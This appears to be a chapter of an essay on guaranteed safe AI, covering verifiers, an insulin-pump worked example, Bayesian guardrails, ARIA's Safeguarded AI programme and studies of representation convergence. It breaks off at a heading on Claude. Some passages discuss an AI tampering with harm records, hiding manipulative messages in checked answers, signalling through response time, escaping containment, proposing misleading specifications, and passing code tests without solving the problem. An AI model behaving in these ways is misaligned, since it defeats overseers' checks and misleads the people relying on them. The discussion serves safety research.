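| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
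| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
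| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same search, looking first where problems are likely |
| 8 | | | The same search, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

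They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by modeling its own sensors exactly and the people around it roughly.

If the verifier can show that an AI system's outputs meet the specification, the guarantee holds even if no one understands the system's reasoning. Wentworth's imaginary AI that thinks in quantum fields would be acceptable if its proposals passed. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a world model to be easier to understand than the policy of a capable system. For example, the rules of chess are far simpler than a strong player's way of choosing moves.

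### An insulin pump

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump for a woman with diabetes. Insulin lowers her blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves it high, which gradually damages her body, and too much can make it fall so low that she faints or dies.

The world model divides her glucose level into four states: High (above 180 milligrams per decilitre), In range (70 to 180), Low (54 to 70) and Dangerous (below 54). The AI's policy is to give a large dose when she is High, a small one when she is In range, and none when she is Low. Given this policy, the world model is a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The hourly probabilities are invented.

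| Now | High next | In range next | Low next | Dangerous next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| In range | 10% | 88% | 2% | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

The specification requires that if she starts In range, the probability of her reaching Dangerous within 24 hours is at most 0.1%.

She can reach Dangerous only from Low. Let L be the probability that she is Low in a given hour. In the next hour, it is at most 0.02 + 0.099 × L. It starts at zero, and if it is at most 0.0222 in one hour, it is at most 0.0222 in the next, so it never exceeds that figure. Therefore

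P(Dangerous within 24 hours) ≤ 24 × 0.0222 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00053

This is about 1 in 1,900, so the policy passes. The exact figure is lower, about 1 in 2,400. Anyone who trusts the table can check the proof in a minute, which puts the verifier at Level 10. The proof uses nothing about the AI except its choice of dose in each state.

### Exercise, and what counts as harm

The table leaves out exercise, which can make glucose fall quickly. Suppose that in each hour of hard exercise she has a 30% chance of going from In range to Low and a 10% chance of going from Low to Dangerous. If she is In range when she starts a two-hour bicycle ride, her chance of reaching Dangerous by the end is 30% × 10% = 3%, more than 50 times the proven bound. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof assumes that she never exercises.

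Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for this kind of error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, then a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If there is a 1% chance each hour that our patient does something the model leaves out, the guarantee covers a full day with probability 0.99²⁴, or only 79%. The specification allows a 0.1% risk, and the proof already uses 0.053 percentage points of that. To stay within the remaining 0.047, the model could be wrong in no more than about one hour in 51,000, or once in nearly six years.

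The designers could make the model more conservative instead. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists what people might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. If our patient might exercise at any hour, the worst case is that she never stops, which gives her about a 40% chance of dangerously low blood sugar within a day. The verifier would reject the policy, and might reject any policy that gives her enough insulin. The designers could limit the model to two hours of exercise a day, but the policy would still fail. The AI would have to find a better policy, perhaps one that asks her to press a button before she exercises, and the guarantee would then depend on her remembering to press it.

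The pump could also compare her glucose readings with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree. However, insulin keeps working for hours after a dose, so the backup might take over too late. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, describes a design that addresses this problem. The verifier checks only that the system stays in a state from which the backup can recover for the next couple of steps. This is much easier than proving that a policy is safe indefinitely. But somebody still has to work out which states are recoverable, and for our patient that depends on how quickly exercise lowers her glucose.

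The specification has a gap too. A pump that never delivers insulin passes it, because her glucose will hardly ever fall, but she may become seriously ill. The designers could add a second specification, that she should spend at most five hours a day in High on average. The AI's policy meets this with just under four hours, and the pump that delivers no insulin fails. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using several specifications for this reason. But these two would still accept a pump that lets her glucose drop to 60 while she is driving, or that wakes her with an alarm every hour of the night. As with a rough translation between ontologies, a capable system that searches hard for the best policy will tend to find the harms that the specifications omit.

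It also matters whether "below 54" refers to her blood or to the sensor. The sensor sits under her skin, where glucose changes more slowly than in the blood, so a policy could keep every reading above 54 while the level in her blood briefly fell below it. This is a mild version of the SmartVault's faked picture. The designers can avoid this problem by giving the world model separate variables for blood and sensor, because they know what blood glucose is and how to measure it independently, but they could not do this for "harm" in general.

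### Bounding harm without knowing which theory is right

Designers could use many world models instead of one and use data to decide between them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how an AI system could then bound the probability of harm. They compared the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which one. The average of their risk estimates might be too low, but the highest can't be lower than the estimate from the member with the right theory.

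Some theories are much less plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by probability. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability, which the data update to a *posterior* probability. Suppose the pump's designers have three theories about our patient (the figures are again invented).

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the proposed dose causes a dangerous low |
|---|---|---|
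| She responds normally | 90% | 0.1% |
| She is sensitive to exercise | 9% | 5% |
| She is extremely sensitive to insulin | 1% | 60% |

The average risk is 1.1%. If she is extremely sensitive to insulin, her actual risk is more than 50 times that.

The rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, and the bound is the highest risk among the theories it keeps. With α = 5%, the rule drops the extreme sensitivity theory and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.4%, it keeps all three theories and the bound is 60%.

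They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule never drops the true theory, however much data arrives, so the bound holds at every step. Suppose we want 95% confidence and the true theory had a prior of 10%. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so we must use the 60% bound and refuse the dose. More data would usually lower a false theory's posterior until the rule dropped it.

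The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. If none of the theories mentions exercise, no value of α will make the system careful about it.

An experiment tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected very little and the machine often exploded. For values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a guardrail with a provable bound may not do much better in practice than one that averages over the theories. Risk also accumulates, so an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

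The part of the paper most relevant to the SmartVault is about tampering. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody *records* harm. The theories agree until the recording fails, and after that the data favour the second theory, which is wrong, just as training data can favour a human simulator over a direct translator. But until the first failure, a small enough α will very probably keep both theories in the set. If the true theory is among the candidates and counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt without anyone having to identify the true theory in advance.

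Bengio's group applied similar caution to the specification itself in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A complete list of unacceptable behaviours would be exponentially long, so any real specification will be ambiguous. They propose building a *Scientist AI*, which has no goals of its own and is trained to explain the world instead of acting in it. One use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking an action if its probability of violating the specification is too high under any plausible interpretation. For example, "do not harm the patient" might mean keeping her glucose above 54, keeping her fit to drive, or not frightening her, and the guardrail would have to consider all of these. The list of plausible interpretations is again crucial, because the system can do nothing if the list is too long and is unsafe if the list omits what people meant.

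The Scientist AI also has to predict what is true rather than what a person would write, a requirement the group explicitly connects to ELK. The proposal therefore depends more on ELK than the rest of the framework does. The Scientist AI's guardrail needs an AI whose theories contain a variable for harm, and a way to identify that variable.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved only that the code was free of certain internal faults, and nothing about the landing itself or whether a transistor might fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so perfect software verification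 would leave the other 80%.

Dickson argues that the most worrying threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that a verifier could check whether a DNA sequence is dangerous before a machine makes it. According to Dickson, predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state. Researchers at Google had recently mapped a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

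The proponents reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model is *sound* if all its predictions are true, even if they leave out a lot. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need to track every molecule. For viruses, Ammann proposes modelling how each of a virus's proteins interacts with the proteins on a tiny patch of cell membrane, to check whether any could help the virus enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. Because the check errs on the side of caution, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

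This answers the claim that safety requires simulating a whole body, but it covers only one kind of harm. DNA can also encode a toxin that poisons people without a virus entering their cells, and a check for viral entry would pass it. As with the pump, somebody has to think of toxins and add them to the specification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that even the biology the proponents need would take something like a thousand years of progress. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, prefers to avoid the biology. A biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This seems the most practical of these proposals, and it works by leaving the judgement about harm to people.

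Dickson also read the proponents as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that they never claimed this, since a specification can include probabilities, as the pump's does. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least requires writing them down. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That may be true, but the only model that accurate could be the AI's own. It would be written in the AI's ontology, and people would have to translate it before they could say which of its states were harmful.

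Some harms may have no workable specification. Dickson asks what one would have to model to prove that a chatbot never misinforms people, since its answer might end up on social media, in a speech or in an email to anyone in the world. It is also unclear what counts as misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots. She thinks it suits fields that people already understand scientifically and that aren't chaotic or dominated by individual choices, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

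A capable AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that passes every check, such as a message that manipulates the people who read it. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. One commenter asked how anyone could specify that an AI won't exploit human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work has uniquely correct answers. Another worked out that people would also have to limit how often they used the system and stop it from signalling through its response time. Ammann suggested a looser requirement that only limits how much freedom the AI has to choose between answers, but this still covers only tasks that someone can state formally.

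A safety proof applies only to a machine that matches its description. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily check that every wire in the one on her bench matches it, and a chatbot's users can't check anything about the computer running it. Ammann thinks cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware could link a proof to its machine. Dickson expects this to require continual physical inspection, which AI companies may not accept.

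Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the framework, made a broader criticism in the comments under Ammann's reply. He said that its advocates point to narrow, well-understood fields when discussing its feasibility and to powerful general AI when explaining why it matters. He called the framework "vaporware" and thought that monitoring a running system would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection about monitoring is weak, because a monitor can check a guarantee that depends on a world model. The objection about scope is stronger. Ammann's main answer is that many narrow applications could add up to something general, and that protecting power grids, water supplies and software would reduce the damage that a hostile AI or person could do. Another commenter said that it was unfair to expect demonstrations less than a year after the paper, when several projects,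 including the British Safeguarded AI programme, had only just received funding.

### What AI-written proofs would help with

Until recently, formal verification took so much expert labour that few companies could afford it. Engineers have still produced seL4, a fully verified core for an operating system, and DARPA, an American defence research agency, has shown that formal methods can eliminate exploitable bugs from larger systems.

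AI is changing this. At the beginning of 2025, Ammann reported that the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems stated in a formal language, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since scored far higher. Errors matter much less when AI writes proofs than in most other tasks, because a checker of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof, however strange it is and whatever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way for such systems to train themselves. One model translates ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements, another tries to prove them, and each success provides training data for both.

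This mostly helps with the verifier. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would be useful for proving theorems, but argued that modelling and specification are harder and that experts have already spent millions of hours on them. He expected AI good enough to transform these tasks to be superintelligent, and therefore to arrive too late. In the pump example, a strong proof system could find a tighter bound than ours in seconds, but the bound would still assume that the patient never exercises.

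Ammann disagrees about the timing. She points to WorldCoder, which uses a language model to write a world model as code, and imagines AI assistants that suggest changes to a specification or find surprising cases that it allows. If asked what was missing from the pump's table, today's language models would very probably mention exercise. This help is useful, and much of it is available before superintelligence. But the models can give it because they learned from human writing about diabetes, so it relies on the shared concepts that a worst-case method is supposed to do without. It would be least reliable for dangers that nobody has written about.

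Verified software is the best case because it often comes with most of its specification. If an AI translates a program from C into the safer language Rust, the original code defines what the new program should do. People still have to decide which kinds of security flaw to rule out. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software too, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks replacing general AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive.

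### Where human concepts come back in, and the price in tractability

Guaranteed safe AI assumes less about how an AI thinks than any other approach here, but it relies more on human concepts outside the AI. People must write the specification in terms that capture what they care about, and the world model must include those terms and everything that affects them. For the pump, people must know that exercise affects blood sugar and that a patient can be harmed even if their blood sugar never falls dangerously low.

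Better tools don't necessarily remove this requirement. At Level 4 of the specification scale, neural networks decide which physical states count as instances of a human concept, such as an injury. Somebody then has to make sure that a network has learned that concept and not something similar. If a learned world model has variables that people don't recognise, they have to find the one that means "injured" before they can write a specification about it. This is ontology identification again, though in a better setting than ELK's, because the designers can choose or reject world models based on how easy they are to read, and test them piece by piece against the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretable model of something as complex as a person may have to be less accurate.

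How tractable the approach is depends heavily on the application. Engineers already prove properties of software and simple controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues list further targets that seem within reach, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Partial success is useful here, unlike for ELK, because verifying one water plant makes it safer even if nobody can verify the next. Verification may also get easier over time. Once a field has a good world model and specification, developers can check new AI systems against them with little extra work, which would keep the alignment tax low.

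Nobody has a specification or a world model that would support a useful guarantee for a general assistant that talks to people, and Ammann doesn't expect this approach to provide such a guarantee. She would contain the assistant and use only the outputs that a verifier can check. Developers would then lose most of a general assistant's value, so the alignment tax would be high for the systems that prompted the worst-case programme.

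## The British Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has put £59m into its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to build guaranteed safe AI in practice. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Partway through, ARIA gave up its plan to develop specialised AI systems and moved its main applications from fields such as energy and clinical trials to computer security.

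### The 2024 plan

In the first thesis, which ARIA published in early 2024, Dalrymple aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through a *gatekeeper*, which would block any action a verifier hadn't approved.

The programme first needed a common language. An engineer who models a power grid might use differential equations for the current, probabilities for the weather and step-by-step logic for the control software, and a verifier for one kind of model often doesn't work on the others. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, that were meant to define a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, controllers and proofs. Together they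 were supposed to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation, which other teams would turn into usable software. ARIA also funded six more teams, with backgrounds that included economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications could reflect what society values.

ARIA set aside £18m, almost a third of the budget, for machine learning. One non-profit would receive all of it and adapt frontier AI techniques to the gatekeeper workflow. ARIA (2025) thought this research could have global consequences if it succeeded, so it required the non-profit to advance the state of the art in governance and security as well. Up to five teams would spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and the winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

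Other teams looked for applications. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project that would use probabilistic models and the verification software PRISM to check AI systems that analyse business processes. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

### Certificates

In every application, an AI system would have to supply a *proof certificate* with its controller. This is a quickly checkable argument that the controller meets its specification in a given world model. In the insulin pump example, one way to make a certificate is to give each state a score, with 0 for High and In range, 0.0011 for Low, and 1 for Dangerous. We then use the world model's table to calculate the patient's average score an hour later.

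| Now | Score now | Average score next hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In range | 0 | 2% × 0.0011 = 0.000022 | 0.000022 |
| Low | 0.0011 | 9.9% × 0.0011 + 0.1% × 1 ≈ 0.001109 | 0.000009 |

The average score never rises by more than 0.000022 an hour. She starts In range with a score of 0, so if we freeze her score when she reaches Dangerous, her average score after 24 hours is at most 24 × 0.000022 ≈ 0.00053. Dangerous scores 1 and no state scores below 0, so the probability that she reaches it is at most that average. This is the same bound as in our earlier proof.

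Anyone can check the certificate with a few multiplications, but finding it is harder. Scoring Low at 0.01 would have given a bound of 0.48%, and scoring it at 0.0001 would have given 2.2%. Both bounds are too weak for a specification that allows 0.1%. A realistic pump would also track glucose as a continuous quantity, along with meals and earlier doses, so nobody could list a score for every state. Instead, a neural network can learn a scoring function, and a small, trusted program can check it. One of ARIA's theory projects, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, works on certificates of this general type.

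### The cancelled machine-learning competition

In November 2025, shortly before the application deadline, ARIA cancelled the £18m competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same pattern in its tests. He therefore expected many of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default", and a dedicated team seemed to him much less valuable than when the programme started.

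Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. When he mentioned this to Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, the chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

His argument is strongest for writing code and proofs, because the METR chart that ARIA published with the interview covers software tasks. The argument is weaker evidence that general models will soon be able to model a hospital or a power grid well enough to support a guarantee. Still, a single £18m team would have had to compete with companies that spend far more, and general models might well have overtaken its specialised ones before the programme ended.

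ARIA moved the £18m into the shared tools and widened their scope from physical control systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple wanted AI companies to train their models on the tools, which ARIA would release as open source. A model that writes ordinary code can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, but cheating is much harder when it has to write a proof, because a proof must cover every case.

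In 2026, ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects could finish. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of providing powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA gave a different reason for this cancellation, saying that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

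### The second thesis

Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and Ammann succeeded him as director. Ammann's thesis, published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, starts from the premise that AI agents can now write software much faster than anyone can check it. She wants to make formal verification fast and cheap enough to keep up.

| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to use it | The same, but for more kinds of system and with AI agents as the main users |
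| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled; general models from AI companies do the work |
| Applications | Physical and business systems, such as energy networks and clinical trials | Cybersecurity first, then hardware and physical systems |
| Contribution to safety | Consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper | Software and infrastructure that can withstand attack |

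Ammann calls the shared language a "meta-ontology". It is meant to combine models that people write in different notations, not to translate an AI system's concepts. It should handle continuous quantities, random events, and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The theorists hope to build it with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Circuit diagrams, flow charts and many other descriptions of systems all show linked objects, so one theory might cover them all. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the foundation of today's SQL databases.

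A database would store this work and accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Each AI agent would have its own copy, so many agents could explore different proofs at once. Ammann also wants tools that help people check the specifications, for example by showing them surprising cases that a specification allows. Once a program can check the proofs, people should focus on the specifications and assumptions, because a mistake there would affect everything built on them.

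Two of the programme's funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, which are scores that engineers use to show that a system settles down. Their approach is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each part of a system relies on assumptions about the other parts, which their own proofs must establish. This matters because nobody could verify a whole power grid in one piece. By August 2026, ARIA had marked 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed, which may only mean that they had finished.

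### Security software first

When Ammann took over, ARIA expected the programme's first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The thesis puts cybersecurity first, and in May 2026 the agency offered £20m for it in a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). ARIA argues that attackers now have the advantage because defenders must secure every way in, while an attacker needs only one. But an attacker who can only send data to a machine has to make its code do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers can specify everything the code may do, and prove that it does nothing else, such an attacker has no flaw to exploit.

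The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA cites a benchmark in which language models could already write a verified program for 82% of formal specifications in the programming language Dafny, but for only 27% in Lean, another programming language. The models started from finished specifications.

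One of the call's software examples involves WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between devices over the internet. Many organisations use it to control who can reach their internal systems. A separate program, the *control plane*, tells each device which others it may contact, and ARIA would like a proof that this program follows the organisation's access policy.

Let A be the set of connections the policy allows and R the set the devices' settings make possible. The specification is roughly R = A. If it only ruled out connections the policy forbids, a network that connected nobody would pass, just as a pump that never delivers insulin passed our first pump specification. To prove R = A, a team would show that it holds for an empty network and that every operation, such as adding a device, changing a key or revoking access, preserves it. It would then hold after any sequence of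 operations.

Revocation complicates even this specification. If an administrator revokes a stolen laptop's access, A changes at once, but R changes only when other devices receive their new settings. Somebody has to decide how long the old access may last. ARIA's list of threats includes an attacker who uses out-of-date settings to move from one machine to others. The proof would also assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the organisation has identified its users correctly.

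Another of ARIA's examples is SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to servers remotely. A single bug in an SSH server can give attackers full control of millions of machines. The attacker is assumed to have no password but can send any data. A team would verify the code that reads incoming data, sets up the encrypted connection and checks the user's identity, including how that code behaves when several processes run at once. The most ambitious version is a complete replacement for existing SSH servers. Public standards already describe the protocol in detail, so the team wouldn't have to invent most of the specification.

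Applicants could propose other targets. ARIA is now giving eight projects a total of £22m, and says they range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Containment is the closest of these goals to the original gatekeeper. A proof that an agent can't get out of a restricted environment doesn't depend on how the agent thinks, though the agent could still misuse whatever access it has or manipulate the people who read its output.

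The call set out eight-week sprints. A team builds and verifies something for six weeks, an independent red team tries to break it for a week, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target. ARIA included the red team because a specification may be incomplete, a list of threats may leave out a real attack, and the hardware or other software may not behave as the proof assumes. The teams must publish their specifications and proofs. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, which puts the end of the first sprint in late October, so it is too early to judge how well their software withstands attack.

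The programme is still accepting proposals. ARIA will review proposals received by 31 October 2026 during November and plans to notify applicants on 30 November. Each successful team can expect £2.5m to £3.5m, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. Projects from the May call must finish by the end of November 2027, so a team that starts in early 2027 will have time for only a few sprints.

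### What the change of plan shows

ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent, and Dalrymple added that projects in information technology get results faster. Neither gave the difficulty of specifying physical systems as a reason. But ARIA required applicants to propose software for which they could "state a meaningful security specification", which is much easier to do for an SSH server than for a clinical trial. The change therefore looks, at least in part, like a retreat to problems where people can write down what they want.

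Software is easier to specify because people invented its basic concepts. A device, a key and a permission are already variables in the program, so a specification can refer to them directly. Hardware is harder to specify. ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe how a processor's instructions work only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and that different chips sometimes reveal ambiguities in the description. Engineers can resolve these ambiguities by deciding what the chip should do, whereas the effect of exercise on a patient's blood sugar has to be learned from evidence.

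The cancelled competition is weak evidence on whether the method is feasible for physical systems, because ARIA stopped before anyone had tried the full method on one. The cancellation suggests that the people running the programme no longer thought a specialised AI system was what they needed most. Dickson had argued that modelling and specification were harder than proving theorems. The 2026 plan is consistent with this, since it relies on outside models for the proofs and funds better ways to write and check specifications.

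Before the programme changed, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates of guaranteed safe AI point to narrow fields to argue that it is feasible, but to general AI to argue that it is important. His objection is stronger now. The 2026 plan is much more realistic about what verification can do soon, but verified software does not change how a powerful system behaves where no verifier is checking it.

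The programme's main justification is now Ammann's earlier answer, that secure infrastructure limits the damage. This is reasonable, but more modest than the original claim. A gatekeeper would have controlled what a powerful AI could do to the world, while a verified SSH server closes one of its routes to doing harm. ARIA estimates that attacks that don't involve phishing, other manipulation of people or compromised suppliers account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

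Ammann still lists physical systems, including energy, transport and medical devices, among later targets, and says that ARIA may open another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that year, so whoever uses the tools afterwards will probably have to carry out any serious test of the original idea.

### Where human concepts come back in, and the price in tractability

In the WireGuard example, a proof can establish that only authorised devices connect, but people decide who should be authorised, how long a revoked device may keep its access and which attacks to worry about. These judgements are easier than defining harm to a patient because they use concepts that the software's designers already share. They get harder when they depend on facts outside the software, such as whether the person holding an authorised laptop is its owner, which the control plane can't check.

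The programme's use of AI could also make it depend on shared concepts in a less obvious way. Ammann expects AI systems to help people write and audit specifications as well as find proofs. A proof checker can catch a false proof even if the AI that wrote it shares no concepts with people, but it can't detect that a specification fails to express what people meant. An AI system that misunderstood them, or wanted to mislead them, could suggest a specification with a gap in it. Ammann acknowledges the general problem. Her plan doesn't require anyone to trust AI blindly, but she says that how much the programme can gain from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and ARIA is monitoring whether they are likely to remain steerable through 2030. To that extent, a method meant to work without trusting the AI depends on ordinary alignment methods succeeding.

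The 2026 plan is much more tractable than the first one. Teams can finish something useful in weeks, attackers can test it, and better AI reduces the work required. To achieve this, ARIA gave up, for now, most of what made the programme a response to ontology mismatch. The 2024 plan would have let a powerful AI with incomprehensible concepts act in the physical world, provided it could prove its actions safe. Nobody yet knows how to write the specifications this would have needed.

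## Whether to spend research effort as a hedge

Most of these programmes' value comes from situations in which ordinary methods fail. Whether the programmes are a good hedge depends on how likely that failure is, how likely they are to succeed, and what their researchers would otherwise achieve in AI safety. Ordinary methods might fail if AI systems don't share our concepts, and since 2024 researchers have gathered some evidence on whether these systems do.

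### Do different models end up with the same concepts?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks get larger and better, their internal representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. This resembles the second part of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different learners find the same abstractions. Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score was the share of picture-caption pairs that appeared in both lists. Stronger language models scored higher, even though they had learned only from text.

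*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores like these can rise with a model's size for reasons unrelated to convergence. A model that uses more numbers to represent each item has more ways to match another model by accident. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the larger models will have a better best match even if they have nothing in common. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, recalculated the score many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The trend towards convergence then mostly disappeared from measures that compare the overall layout of two representations. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours,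 but not on how far apart they were.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the only other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. A vision model could then find other cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions about the same make of car. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, so the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours shared fewer than 0.1 items on average, down from about 1.4. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language models held up only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection, which tests broad categories.

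Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones didn't continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Longer captions helped, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, so the gap isn't only due to details that captions leave out.

Whether two models have "converged" therefore depends on the test, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) starts from this point. The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from the shared architecture. But the researchers used one of the layout measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so this result may be partly an artefact too.

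Even perfect agreement between models would not settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose the same pattern appears in a network when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow in the dark. The pattern might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Similarly, the SmartVault's owner cannot tell whether a pattern represents "diamond" or "diamond or picture of a diamond", and finding the same pattern in a second model would not help her.

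### Do they match ours?

These studies compare models with one another, but alignment depends on how models compare with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties, such as physical or social ones, that people and 21 language models associate with words. On abstract words, the correlation between one group of people and another was about 0.91, while the strongest models' correlation with people was only about 0.33. Larger models were not reliably closer. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) found that, in a game about colours, vision-language models often matched people on words like "banana" and "pig" but differed greatly on words like "danger" and "hope".

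However, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models with larger internal dimensions, and models trained to follow instructions, organised concepts more like people do. The same was true for 213 emotion words.

The results fit Yudkowsky's guess that AI systems will share our concepts of things in the environment more than our concepts that depend on what we are like. They don't show that the differences are dangerous, since a system could associate hope with a different colour than we do and still do what we ask. All of these models learned from text and photographs that people made, so their agreement is weak evidence about a future system that learns mostly from its own experiments.

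### What Anthropic found in Claude

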